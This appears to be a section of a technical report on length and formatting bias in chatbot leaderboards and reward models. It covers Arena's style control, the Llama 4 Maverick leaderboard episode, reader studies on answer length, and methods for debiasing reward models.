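Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern on a rival leaderboard. It describes a chat service that occasionally asked users to compare two answers mid-conversation. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any adjustment. When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, it dropped to fourth and GPT-5 Chat took first place. Controlling for length alone also put GPT-5 Chat first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fourth.

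### How Arena uses style control in 2026

Arena still publishes its rankings for text, uploaded images, documents and web search both with and without style control. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has used unadjusted scores by default since August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently. This implies that adjusted scores were the default elsewhere.

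Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary conversation with one model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the earlier replies had an advantage. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

The style coefficients don't seem to have changed much, at least up to mid-2025. LMArena (2025) analyzed votes from April to July of that year and described the coefficients as fairly stable over time. It plotted them without listing their values, so the 2024 table is still the best guide to their size.

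Liu (2026) independently analysed votes from the same period, using 11 features that a program could measure without understanding the answers. When one winning and one losing answer were picked at random, the features could be used to identify the winner 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Word count was by far the best predictor. When the regression included the other features, answers with more bullet points were slightly less likely to win.

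### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a downloadable model. In its announcement, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena but attributed it to an "experimental chat version". The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Maverick quickly took second place on LMArena. Developers who tried the downloadable model found it performed noticeably worse.

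LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, often with emoticons. With style control, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The released model ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

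LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected model providers to, and that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that this version was optimised for chat and that it experimented with many variants. Heise also points out that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained the models on test sets, and blamed uneven quality on services still adjusting their software to run them.

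The experimental version fell three places under style control, but the released model was 30 places lower. The two drops aren't directly comparable, because many models had nearly equal scores and a small difference in score could move a model several places. Still, length and formatting probably don't explain the whole gap. Meta's customisation may also have improved the content of the answers, or voters may have liked features that style control didn't adjust for.

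Some evidence supports the second explanation. In April 2025, Arena added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to its regression, with Gemini 2.0 Flash classifying the tone. The experimental Maverick and Grok-3, another model with an expressive style, dropped in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, so cheerfulness alone doesn't explain the votes. Arena suggests that some users who got very negative answers had asked the model to insult them.

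Arena now requires a company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. This stops a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another under the same name, but the company can still tune the model it releases to voters' tastes.

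### Does the adjustment remove something users value?

Critics can object that style control penalises good answers for being thorough. LMSYS itself gives the example of a reasoning question on which one model explains each step. The explanation makes the answer both longer and better, and the regression may attribute some of the improvement to length.

If stronger models simply wrote more, the regression could attribute their advantage to their own scores rather than to length. It estimates the coefficient for length mostly from votes on the same pairs of models, in which the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt. But a model may write more on the prompts where it has more to contribute, so this comparison doesn't fully separate length from quality either.

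A single coefficient also treats all extra length alike. Suppose each additional unit of length raises an answer's log-odds of winning a vote by 0.25, whether it consists of explanation or padding. Subtracting 0.25 is right for a model that pads its answers, but it takes away credit that a model with useful explanations has earned. Leaving the scores unadjusted lets the model that pads keep credit it hasn't earned.

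Such coefficients are hard to interpret. For example, Scale AI found that its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. It suggests that they associated the delay with careful thought, but acknowledges that a factor missing from its regression may explain the preference.

Liu tried to answer the objection by looking at models with similar overall win rates. If style only stood in for a model's ability, it should stop predicting the winner when two models are about equally able. Its accuracy fell only to 58.5%, compared with 53% for predictions from the models' overall win rates. But 58.5% is too close to chance to support Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models. Two models with equal records can also write answers of very different quality to a particular prompt, and the better answer may be the one with more detail. In these close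 contests, the coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14, which suggests that much of the apparent preference for length in the full data came from stronger models writing more. Liu's regression, unlike Arena's, had no separate score for each model to account for this.

The best defence of style control is that it only estimates how two models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting, without assuming that these features are worthless. Someone who likes detailed, well-organised answers can consult the unadjusted ranking, which Arena still publishes. A large gap between a model's two ranks is also useful, because it shows that the model's success depends heavily on how it presents its answers.

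The adjusted ranking also gives developers less reason to pad answers, since longer answers raise a model's position only if voters like the additions more than they usually like extra length. Only an experiment could show how much of the adjustment is justified, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials.

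## When is a longer or more formatted answer really better?

A longer answer is better when the extra words help the reader understand or do something, and lists and headings are useful when they make the content easier to find or follow. Few studies measure these benefits directly. Most measure which answer people prefer, and researchers disagree about how much of the preference for length is a mistake.

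### Two views of the preference for length

On one view, extra length is an error that developers should remove. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark of prompts for which a short answer is enough. More text doesn't make these answers more adequate, but it takes time to read and costs developers money, because companies typically charge them by the token.

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that the preference for longer answers is partly legitimate because some questions need longer answers than others. A reward model that treats length as pure noise therefore loses some of what people value. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a method for removing length bias, but even they doubt that people's preferences are entirely independent of length. They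 note that thorough explanations tend to be long and that users sometimes ask for detail.

The two sides agree about many individual questions. Bu and colleagues, for example, would also give a short answer to someone who asks what makes garlic spicy. The two sides disagree about how much of a dataset's overall preference for length a reward model should keep.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) instructs raters to judge wordiness by what the prompt calls for. For a yes-or-no question, it counts a plain "yes" as succinct and an answer that restates the question and gives reasons as verbose. But the top of the wordiness scale covers both repetition and "rich and insightful detail", so a high rating doesn't show whether the extra text was useful.

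### Why preference pairs can't settle it

Suppose that in some dataset every extra 100 words contain exactly one extra fact. Some raters might give an answer 0.3 points for each fact and nothing for length. Others might give 0.3 points for each 100 words and nothing for facts. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both groups would prefer an answer that is 100 words longer 57% of the time. Their labels reveal only a total:

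advantage of the longer answer = value of one more fact + value of 100 more words

To divide that total between length and content, we need pairs in which only one of them changes, not more pairs of the same kind.

AI and clinician replies to patients differ in more than length. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and a satisfaction score of 3.96, while clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and 3.05. Longer clinician replies tended to score higher (coefficient 0.23), but there was no clear relationship between length and score among AI replies (0.10). Detail might matter less once a reply is long, but the two coefficients are too close to show a real difference. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* found that chatbot replies to patients also contained more medical information, reassurance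 and structure than physicians' replies. Any of these could explain why people rated them higher.

### Separating information from length

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. This is roughly how much varied material the answer contains given the prompt, so repeating a paragraph doesn't increase it.

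GPT-4 wrote answers to the AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, then compared them with its ordinary answers. An answer pasted three times in a row was longer but had no new information, and it won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

So GPT-4 did not reward all extra text. But pasting an answer three times is much cruder than the padding chatbots usually produce, and the detailed answers differed in both content and length. Entropy also doesn't measure usefulness, since unrelated details count as information.

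Hu and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers being tested with two sets of reference answers from GPT-4. One set contained GPT-4's ordinary answers, and the other contained answers it wrote to fit specified length ranges, each 200 words wide. The percentages show how often people preferred the answer being tested.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Against ordinary references | Against references in the same length range |
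|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% |

Matching the lengths roughly halved the advantage of the detailed answers, from 11.6 points above an even split to 6.0. A longer reference usually also contains more information, so this doesn't show whether people wanted the information or just the length. In one example about whether a tweet was offensive, people preferred a fairly short answer to a very long analysis that GPT-4 chose.

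Hu and colleagues criticise length-controlled AlpacaEval because it gave the concise answers a win rate of 35.2%, when people chose them only 10.8% of the time. That criticism seems unfair, because the adjusted rate is for answers of equal length and is better compared with the 29.6% in the last column. On that comparison, the length-controlled rates come closer to people's choices for all three kinds of answer.

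Much of the gain from DPO also remained when the references were of similar length. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO raised the largest Tülu 2 model's win rate by 8.3 points against ordinary references and by 7.0 points against length-matched ones.

### How the reward changes with length

Zhao and colleagues trained a reward model on about 30,000 of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless pairs, then trained a small network to predict its scores from the number of tokens alone. The predicted reward rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens, and more slowly and less steadily between 100 and 200. Above 200 tokens, they could not distinguish the relationship from noise.

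Scores that Hu and colleagues collected from ten other reward models loosely fit this pattern. They averaged 1.2 for concise answers, 3.2 for ordinary ones and 4.1 for detailed ones, so the gain from concise to ordinary was more than twice the gain from ordinary to detailed.

If the first few sentences of an answer usually help the reader most, the curve should flatten, as it does. But length was the network's only input, so the curve combines any bias with any real quality that correlates with length. Answers in this collection average fewer than 80 tokens, according to Park and colleagues' figures, so the flat stretch above 200 tokens may partly reflect a shortage of long examples.

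### What happens when a reward model stops relying on length

Bu and colleagues trained reward models on the WebGPT data and counted how often each one disagreed with the annotators. They reported these disagreements separately for pairs where the annotators preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. One correction for length bias balanced the data by length, as Singhal and colleagues had done. Another, Odin, learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. Bu and colleagues' own method adjusts how much length counts for each prompt.

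| Reward model | Failures, longer answer preferred | Failures, shorter answer preferred | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
| Balanced data | 44.3% | 37.2% | 59.1% |
| Odin | 45.1% | 39.1% | 57.9% |
| Adaptive | 30.5% | 46.6% | 63.2% |

Both established corrections more than doubled the failure rate on pairs where annotators had preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these questions "length-sensitive" and conclude that the corrections suppress a legitimate preference, but they sorted the pairs only by which answer had won. A rule that always picks the longer answer would never fail on these pairs and would always fail on pairs where the shorter answer won. Any reward model that relies less on length will tend to do worse on the first group and better on the second, whether or not the extra length was useful.

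The fall in overall accuracy is more informative because it shows that length helped predict the labels. But the labels may partly reflect the raters' habit of treating length as a sign of quality.

Their best evidence comes from the policies they trained afterwards. GPT-4o compared answers from a policy trained with Odin with answers from one trained with the standard reward model. On questions where annotators had preferred the longer of the two original answers, the Odin policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%. On the other questions it won 30% and lost 22%. The policies wrote new answers, so sorting the questions by the original ones did not determine the result in advance. A judge that only favoured length would have no obvious reason to prefer different policies on the two groups, so some questions probably do deserve longer answers.

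### What layout does for readers

*How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) reports that 79% of test users always scanned a new page and only 16% read it word by word. It also describes the best-known test of layout, in which Jakob Nielsen, a web usability specialist, and John Morkes made five versions of a website about Nebraska and had people perform the same tasks with each. They measured performance by time, errors, memory and grasp of the site's structure. The figures below are improvements over the original version, which used promotional language.

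| Version | Improvement in usability |
|---|---|
| Concise, with about half the words | 58% |
| Same text, laid out for scanning | 47% |
| Neutral language | 27% |
| All three changes | 124% |

The scannable version gives the clearest evidence about formatting because it kept the original words. In the sample paragraph, the only change was to put six tourist attractions in a bulleted list. The concise version of that paragraph omits the visitor numbers, so a reader who wanted those would be worse off. Every version was compared with boastful marketing copy, so the gains over good plain prose might be smaller. *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages* reports an even larger improvement, 159%, after a similar rewrite of pages from the website of Sun, a computer company.

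Nielsen estimated in *How Little Do Users Read?* that people spend only 4.4 more seconds on a page for every 100 words added, enough to read about 18 of them. People may read a chatbot's answer more closely because they asked for it. But in *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health questions, participants scanned longer answers more often, and still tended to say they valued the length.

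Experiments with AI text suggest that layout can save effort without improving understanding. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students read AI reasoning as a debate transcript, as a dozen separate attempts with vote counts, or as a graph of connected steps. Comprehension was similar for all three formats (79% to 82%), but the graph took less effort than the separate attempts, by 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The formats also differed in content, so layout may not fully explain the difference in effort.

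Highlighting, including bold text, has had mixed results. In *HoT* (2025), people checked AI answers faster when key facts were highlighted. It also cites earlier work in which poorly chosen highlights made readers less accurate. According to *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024), researchers disagree on whether such features help people remember a text or distract them from it.

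### Different requests need different answers

Step-by-step instructions are probably the best case for a numbered list, because someone following them looks away after each step and has to find their place again. The direct evidence is thin. *Introducing SKYSET* (2015) describes a very small test in which people found several pieces of information over five times faster in a structured format than in an ordinary document, but the format's inventor ran the test. Length helps here if it supplies a missing step or a warning, but long technical answers often contain neither. *When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026), a study of questions about hardware design code, classed 69.1% of AI answers as wordy, compared with 5.8% of accepted human answers. Wordiness was worst when the user wanted code written and mild for conceptual questions. Yet the AI answers scored better on readability for 58.3% of the questions,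 and the human answers for 35.1%.

Extra text can also make a model's later answers in a conversation worse. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated users who revealed a coding task bit by bit. Models scored 55.3 in the conversations with the shortest replies and 42.5 in those with the longest. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more guesses about what the user wants, which then confuse the model. On one of the other tasks, however, models did worse with the shortest replies.

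A table should help with comparisons because the reader can look along a row without having to remember every figure. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people chose between cars using either a search engine or an AI tool. Those with the AI tool were faster and about as accurate on routine choices, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the tool gave the wrong cargo space, having used the figure with the rear seats up. The experiment didn't vary the layout, so it can't show whether a table would have exposed the mistake or made it look more authoritative.

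Factual questions usually need only a short answer, plus whatever the reader needs to check it. The evidence on explanation length is better for these questions than for other requests. Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues compared long explanations (medians of 64 to 115 words) with bare answers that included a statement of confidence (a median of about 9 words). The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a reader would trust a random correct answer more than a random incorrect one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, where guessing gives 0.5.

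*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. An older experiment, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), found that longer explanations helped people who read them on a screen judge whether an answer was right, but made people who heard them worse at it. An explanation may help only if it contains evidence that people can check, and listeners can't easily go back to that evidence.

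A longer argument can include more evidence, qualifications and objections. A list shows how many reasons there are, but it can hide how they depend on one another. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), answers tailored to the reader were 21 words longer, and length did not predict how far opinions moved. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of length from the effect of tailoring. Changing someone's mind isn't a benefit in itself, so a more useful experiment would measure whether readers can find the weak point in an argument or explain the other side's case.

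Emotional conversations have the least direct evidence. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), people valued a chatbot that listened without immediately offering solutions, which a list of seven coping strategies would not do. But they also valued practical advice, so the right reply depends on what the person wants at that moment. *Empathy AI in healthcare*, which had only 30 raters, found that longer replies scored higher for compassion and recommended thorough replies. By contrast, a benchmark in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) penalises replies over 300 words, and more heavily those over 480, on the assumption that very long replies may cause stress.

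Outsiders' ratings can't show whether longer replies help distressed people more. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, had 556 people rate replies to other people's experiences, so none of them were judging comfort they had received. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports that untrained raters often fail to notice when a reply endorses what the user has said, while clinically trained raters can see it. Researchers would need to give distressed people replies of different lengths and ask how they feel afterwards, and preferably again some days later.

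### Measuring what the reader gains

One way to test this is to hold the content fixed, vary one feature and measure what the reader gains. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) comes close to this. In a randomised study with 4,563 readers and 31 texts, an AI model simplified the wording but kept the content, and comprehension rose by about 4 percentage points. The researchers had shortened the texts after noticing in a pilot that long ones could turn a test of understanding into a search for the right passage.

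Researchers could test whether a list helps by writing the same steps as a list and as good prose, including the words that connect the steps, and showing each reader only one version. They would then measure how many readers complete the task, how long it takes and how many mistakes they make. They could test length alone by comparing a compact answer with a wordier one that makes the same points. If the longer answer adds an example or a warning, they also need to compare answers of equal length with and without that addition.

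*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in a reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding, while concrete elaboration was associated with higher odds. The most confused students may have received the longest replies, so the researchers call for experiments that vary length and elaboration separately. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) found that in conversations about finance, longer replies were associated with less misunderstanding when the text was hard to read, perhaps because the extra words explained the difficult ones.

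Testing whether a longer or more formatted answer is better must measure something other than readers' confidence or approval. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 people's confidence in their predictions of a model's behavior from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) often trusted the worse of two answers when it was clearer or more detailed.

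A longer answer can help more readers and still not be worth the extra reading time. Suppose 80% of readers complete a task correctly with a 100-word answer and 90% with a 300-word one. At the reading speed Nielsen assumed, the additional 200 words take about 50 seconds to read, so for every ten readers, one more succeeds and the group spends a little over eight more minutes reading. That time is well spent if the task is giving a child medicine, but not if it is choosing a font.

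## Which corrections make models rely less on length and formatting?

Developers can make a reward model rely less on length and formatting by correcting the preference pairs, the model itself or its scores. Some of these corrections barely change the model's overall accuracy. However, a reward model that stops favouring long answers often gets worse at recognising when a long answer is better, and this loss may not show up in overall accuracy. Developers can also give the finished chatbot written rules.

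### Changing the preference pairs

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) build counterfactual pairs to separate the effect of length from that of content. Suppose a reward model scores answer A, with 250 words, above answer B, with 120. They automatically edit A into several versions about as long as B and use a classifier to check that each keeps A's meaning. If shortening A reverses the ranking in more than half of the comparisons, they conclude that A won because of its length. They then add a training pair in which B is labelled better than the shortened A.

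They also make worse versions of A that are equally long, for example by removing details or substituting other information, and train the reward model to prefer the original. This second kind of pair matters because a reward model that ignored length would still need to learn to recognize good content.

Kim and colleagues report that the retrained reward models showed less length bias and that the resulting policies wrote more concise answers. The method requires a good deal of rewriting and a new round of training. The label in favour of B still comes from the biased reward model's scores at equal length, so if those scores are wrong about the content, training on the new pair reinforces the mistake.

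Tie training doesn't require anyone to decide which answer is better. Developers add pairs of equally good answers that differ in some surface feature, and pick the "winner" at random. If m is the reward model's margin between the two answers, the average loss over both possible labels is

½ × [−log sigmoid(m) − log sigmoid(−m)]

The loss on ties is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero. With a margin of 2 it is 1.13, whichever answer the model scores higher. The model can therefore reduce its loss on ties only by making its scores depend less on the feature. Ties also avoid both causes of a learned length bias, because winners are not longer than losers on average, and the answers don't differ in quality, so length can't correlate with it.

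Some ties affect training much more than others. For a tie with margin m, the push towards indifference is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a margin of 2 produces a push more than seven times as strong as a margin of 0.2. Moya and colleagues use this to train on fewer ties. They first train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure its margin on each candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs plus the selected ties.

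They tested this with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on two tasks in which a misleading feature predicted the preferred answer during training but the rejected one in the test. One task used invented hotel profiles like those in the earlier work on spurious features. In the other, the safer of two replies was always the better one, and it usually contained more emojis than the other reply during training but fewer in the test.

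| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones, but on the emoji task it took 500 selected ties to do so. Even with those 500, the model chose the wrong reply in almost a third of the emoji tests, so the ties had reduced its reliance on emoji but not eliminated it.

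The researchers could make perfect ties because they controlled the features. They replaced irrelevant hotel details or deleted emojis, which changed nothing of value. Perfect ties are harder to make for length. If the longer of two "equal" answers contains a useful example, a random label teaches the model that the example is worthless. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties from natural data and how many to use.

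Developers can also keep their existing training pairs and change how much weight each one gets. *Patterning in Practice* estimates how giving more weight to each pair would affect the reward model's performance on RM-Bench. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in that benchmark's Easy comparisons, and the incorrect answer does in its Hard comparisons. The researchers chose weights for the pairs that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, then retrained a nine-billion-parameter reward model on the reweighted Skywork data.

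Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard, to 56.6%, and fell by 14.0 points on Easy, to 73.6%. The overall score barely changed. RM-Bench also supplied the target, so RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, is a more independent check. Accuracy on that test fell by 1.4 points. A finer target, which treated subjects such as chat and code separately, raised accuracy on Hard by 10.2 points and lowered it on Easy by only 5.6, but it also lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

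This method's weights, computed for the nine-billion-parameter model, also worked for smaller and larger models of the same family, so developers need not repeat the calculation. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could also trace an unwanted drop on safety questions to a small class of training examples.

### Giving length its own score

Another approach changes the reward model's design instead of the labels. *ODIN* (2024), an influential early example, uses a reward model with two outputs, or heads, that share the same internal features. Training pushes one head to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The first head is meant to capture length's influence on the labels, and developers discard it before they train the policy.

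The researchers report that this correction almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length and produced a significantly better policy. However, Bu and colleagues found that it also made the policy weaker on questions where annotators had preferred the longer answer.

Zhao and colleagues point out another weakness in Odin, which measures the relation between length and reward with a correlation that detects only linear trends. Suppose a reward model adds one point at 200 words and nothing at 100 or 300. If the three lengths are equally common, the correlation is zero, but a policy can still gain a point by writing 200 words.

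In their own method, Zhao and colleagues train the reward model to be uncorrelated with the predictions of the curve they fitted between length and reward. They alternate between training the reward model and the curve, eight steps each, so that the curve stays accurate as the reward model changes. The corrected reward model was less accurate on pairs where the longer answer had won, more accurate on the others, and slightly less accurate overall. They argue that this trade-off is acceptable. The longer answer had won 58% of their test pairs, so a model that relies on length has an unearned advantage on that test. But some of the lost accuracy may have come from pairs where the longer answer was better.

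### Subtracting the usual reward for each length

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct its scores afterwards instead. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they look at the average score of other answers of about the same length:

calibrated reward = reward − average reward of answers of similar length

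Suppose, to take invented numbers, that answers of around 300 words average 2.0 points and answers of around 100 words average 1.0.

| | A: 300 words | B: 100 words | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 2.3 | 1.6 | +0.7 |
| Average at that length | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Calibrated reward | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

A scores a little above the average for its length, while B scores well above the average for its length, so B now wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's predicted chance of winning falls from 67% to 43%.

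The calculation is right only if long answers are, on average, no better than short ones, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. If 0.6 of the one-point difference between the averages reflects real quality, only 0.4 should be subtracted from A's lead. A should then still win by 0.3, but calibration would have reversed the correct verdict.

The method also needs plenty of answers at every length, and a bonus that changes gradually with length. Huang and colleagues fit a smooth curve that gives more weight to answers of nearly the same length, so they don't have to choose what counts as "similar". Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor.

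Across 33 reward models, calibration raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by 3.1 points on average, with results ranging from a loss of 1.0 point to a gain of 9.2. Models with a strong length bias improved most, and those with little bias hardly changed. Subtracting one point from the reward for every 1,000 characters raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average. Calibration can also correct for any other feature that a program can count, including Markdown.

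A later test shows that it can overshoot badly. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied both corrections to two reward models and measured the models' accuracy on RM-Bench.

| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (2B) | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
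| | Calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| | Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

A reward model that judged only correctness should do about equally well on Easy and Hard. Calibration brought GRM close to equal accuracy on the two. It made FsfairX switch from favouring elaborate answers to favouring plain ones, but FsfairX's overall accuracy did not change, so that score alone would not show the effect of calibration.

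One possible reason is that the averages pool answers to different prompts. If code questions tend to get long answers and high scores, the curve will be steeper than it would be for answers to any one prompt. Fein and colleagues raise this concern about corrections fitted to pooled data, because reward models usually compare answers to the same prompt.

### Editing what the reward model has learned

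Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal representation of an answer, which is a long list of numbers. Before this change, an older reward model in their mathematics test scored padded answers higher, while several newer ones scored them lower. A fixed penalty for length would therefore correct the older model but make the newer ones worse.

To find out how a reward model represents wordiness, they average its internal numbers over padded correct solutions and over concise correct solutions, and take the difference. This gives a direction p, scaled to length one. They then remove that direction from every answer's representation h:

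corrected h = h − (p · h) × p

Reward models typically compute the final score as a weighted sum of these numbers. Removing the direction therefore removes any bonus or penalty for wordiness, so researchers don't have to know in advance which of the two a model applies.

As intended, the method moved the correlation between length and score in both directions. On RewardBench 2, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older model and rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for one of the newer models. Fein and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate improved for four of the five reward models. Their method did better than Huang and colleagues' calibration on both measures.

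The correction appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, from an average of 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2. But the researchers' statistical test for "no worse than before" allowed a loss of up to five points, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on that leaderboard. The direction also doesn't carry over perfectly from one kind of question to another, so they computed a new one for AlpacaEval from 293 prompts. When they tried the same approach on sycophancy, they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or making some other sacrifice.

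Shinoda and colleagues adjust individual neurons in the reward model. They count five features in a sample of answers: characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words shared with the prompt. Then they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with each feature, under 2% of the total, and fix them at their median activity. In one example, FsfairX scored a long, formatted answer that attributed autumn colours to an invented "autumn hormone" slightly higher than a short, correct one. With the neurons fixed, it scored the correct answer higher.

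This method avoided the large losses that calibration caused on Easy pairs, but corrected much less. GRM's accuracy on Hard rose by only 1.9 points, and FsfairX's fell by 0.8. When the researchers used the corrected GRM to label training data for Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%, although the answers were no shorter. A length penalty raised the rate further, to 44.5%, and cut length by 28%, but the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.45 to 7.29.

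### Pairs where people preferred the shorter answer

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only the weights that turn the model's internal representation into a score. They prepare an edit for each of seven features, including length, formatting, emojis and confident wording, and set its strength to keep the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. Given a new dataset, the method measures which features most affect the scores and applies the matching edits. This step doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

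To test it, they built Arena-StyleConflict from 140,000 human votes on Arena. They kept votes with a clear winner on single-turn English questions that were not about code. The final test has 1,000 pairs in which one answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but people preferred the shorter one. The test uses the original answers, so rewriting could not have changed their content by accident.

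| Reward model | Original | Fine-tuned on counterfactual pairs | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 22.9% | 26.5% | 39.7% |
| GRM 3B | 36.2% | 38.9% | 43.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3% | 35.3% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2 7B | 50.7% | 48.2% | 69.6% |
| GRM 8B | 34.1% | 36.3% | 45.2% |
| Average | 32.8% | 37.0% | 50.8% |

The edits raised the reward models' agreement with people on these pairs from about a third to about half. That is a large increase for such a small edit, and larger than the increase from fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs.

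It is hard to say how much of this gain is better judgement. The shorter answer won in every pair in the test, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%. InternLM2's 69.6% could mean that it is now better at identifying good short answers, or that it now picks short answers more often in general. The other two benchmarks that Liu, Miao and colleagues used have the same limitation, because the more stylish or otherwise embellished answer is always the worse one. Testing on a matching set of votes in which the longer answer won would distinguish between the two explanations. A score of 100% is also not the right goal, because some votes are careless, and selecting votes that go against the usual preference for length probably collects a disproportionate share of them.

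When Liu, Miao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the original Mistral reward model, its answers grew from 274 words to 331. With the edited reward model, they averaged 285 words, and an LLM judge rated them slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). Llama 3.2 3B also wrote shorter answers when trained with the edited reward model, and their quality was practically the same.

### Written rules

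Developers can also tell a model directly how long its answers should be and when to use lists. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. In the first version, OpenAI asked models to be "thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI describes the style section of a later version as default formatting guidance, meant to make answers clear and usable whether they use bullet points, code or speech.

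Anthropic gives Claude more specific rules in its system prompt, the instructions it places before each conversation in its app. In an earlier version, published in *System Prompts*, Anthropic told Claude not to use lists in casual or emotional conversations unless the user asked. The stricter June 2026 version, published in *Claude Fable 5 System Prompts* (2026), limited formatting to the minimum needed for clarity and allowed lists only on request or when the content made them essential. It barred bullet points from reports and explanations unless the user wanted a list or ranking.

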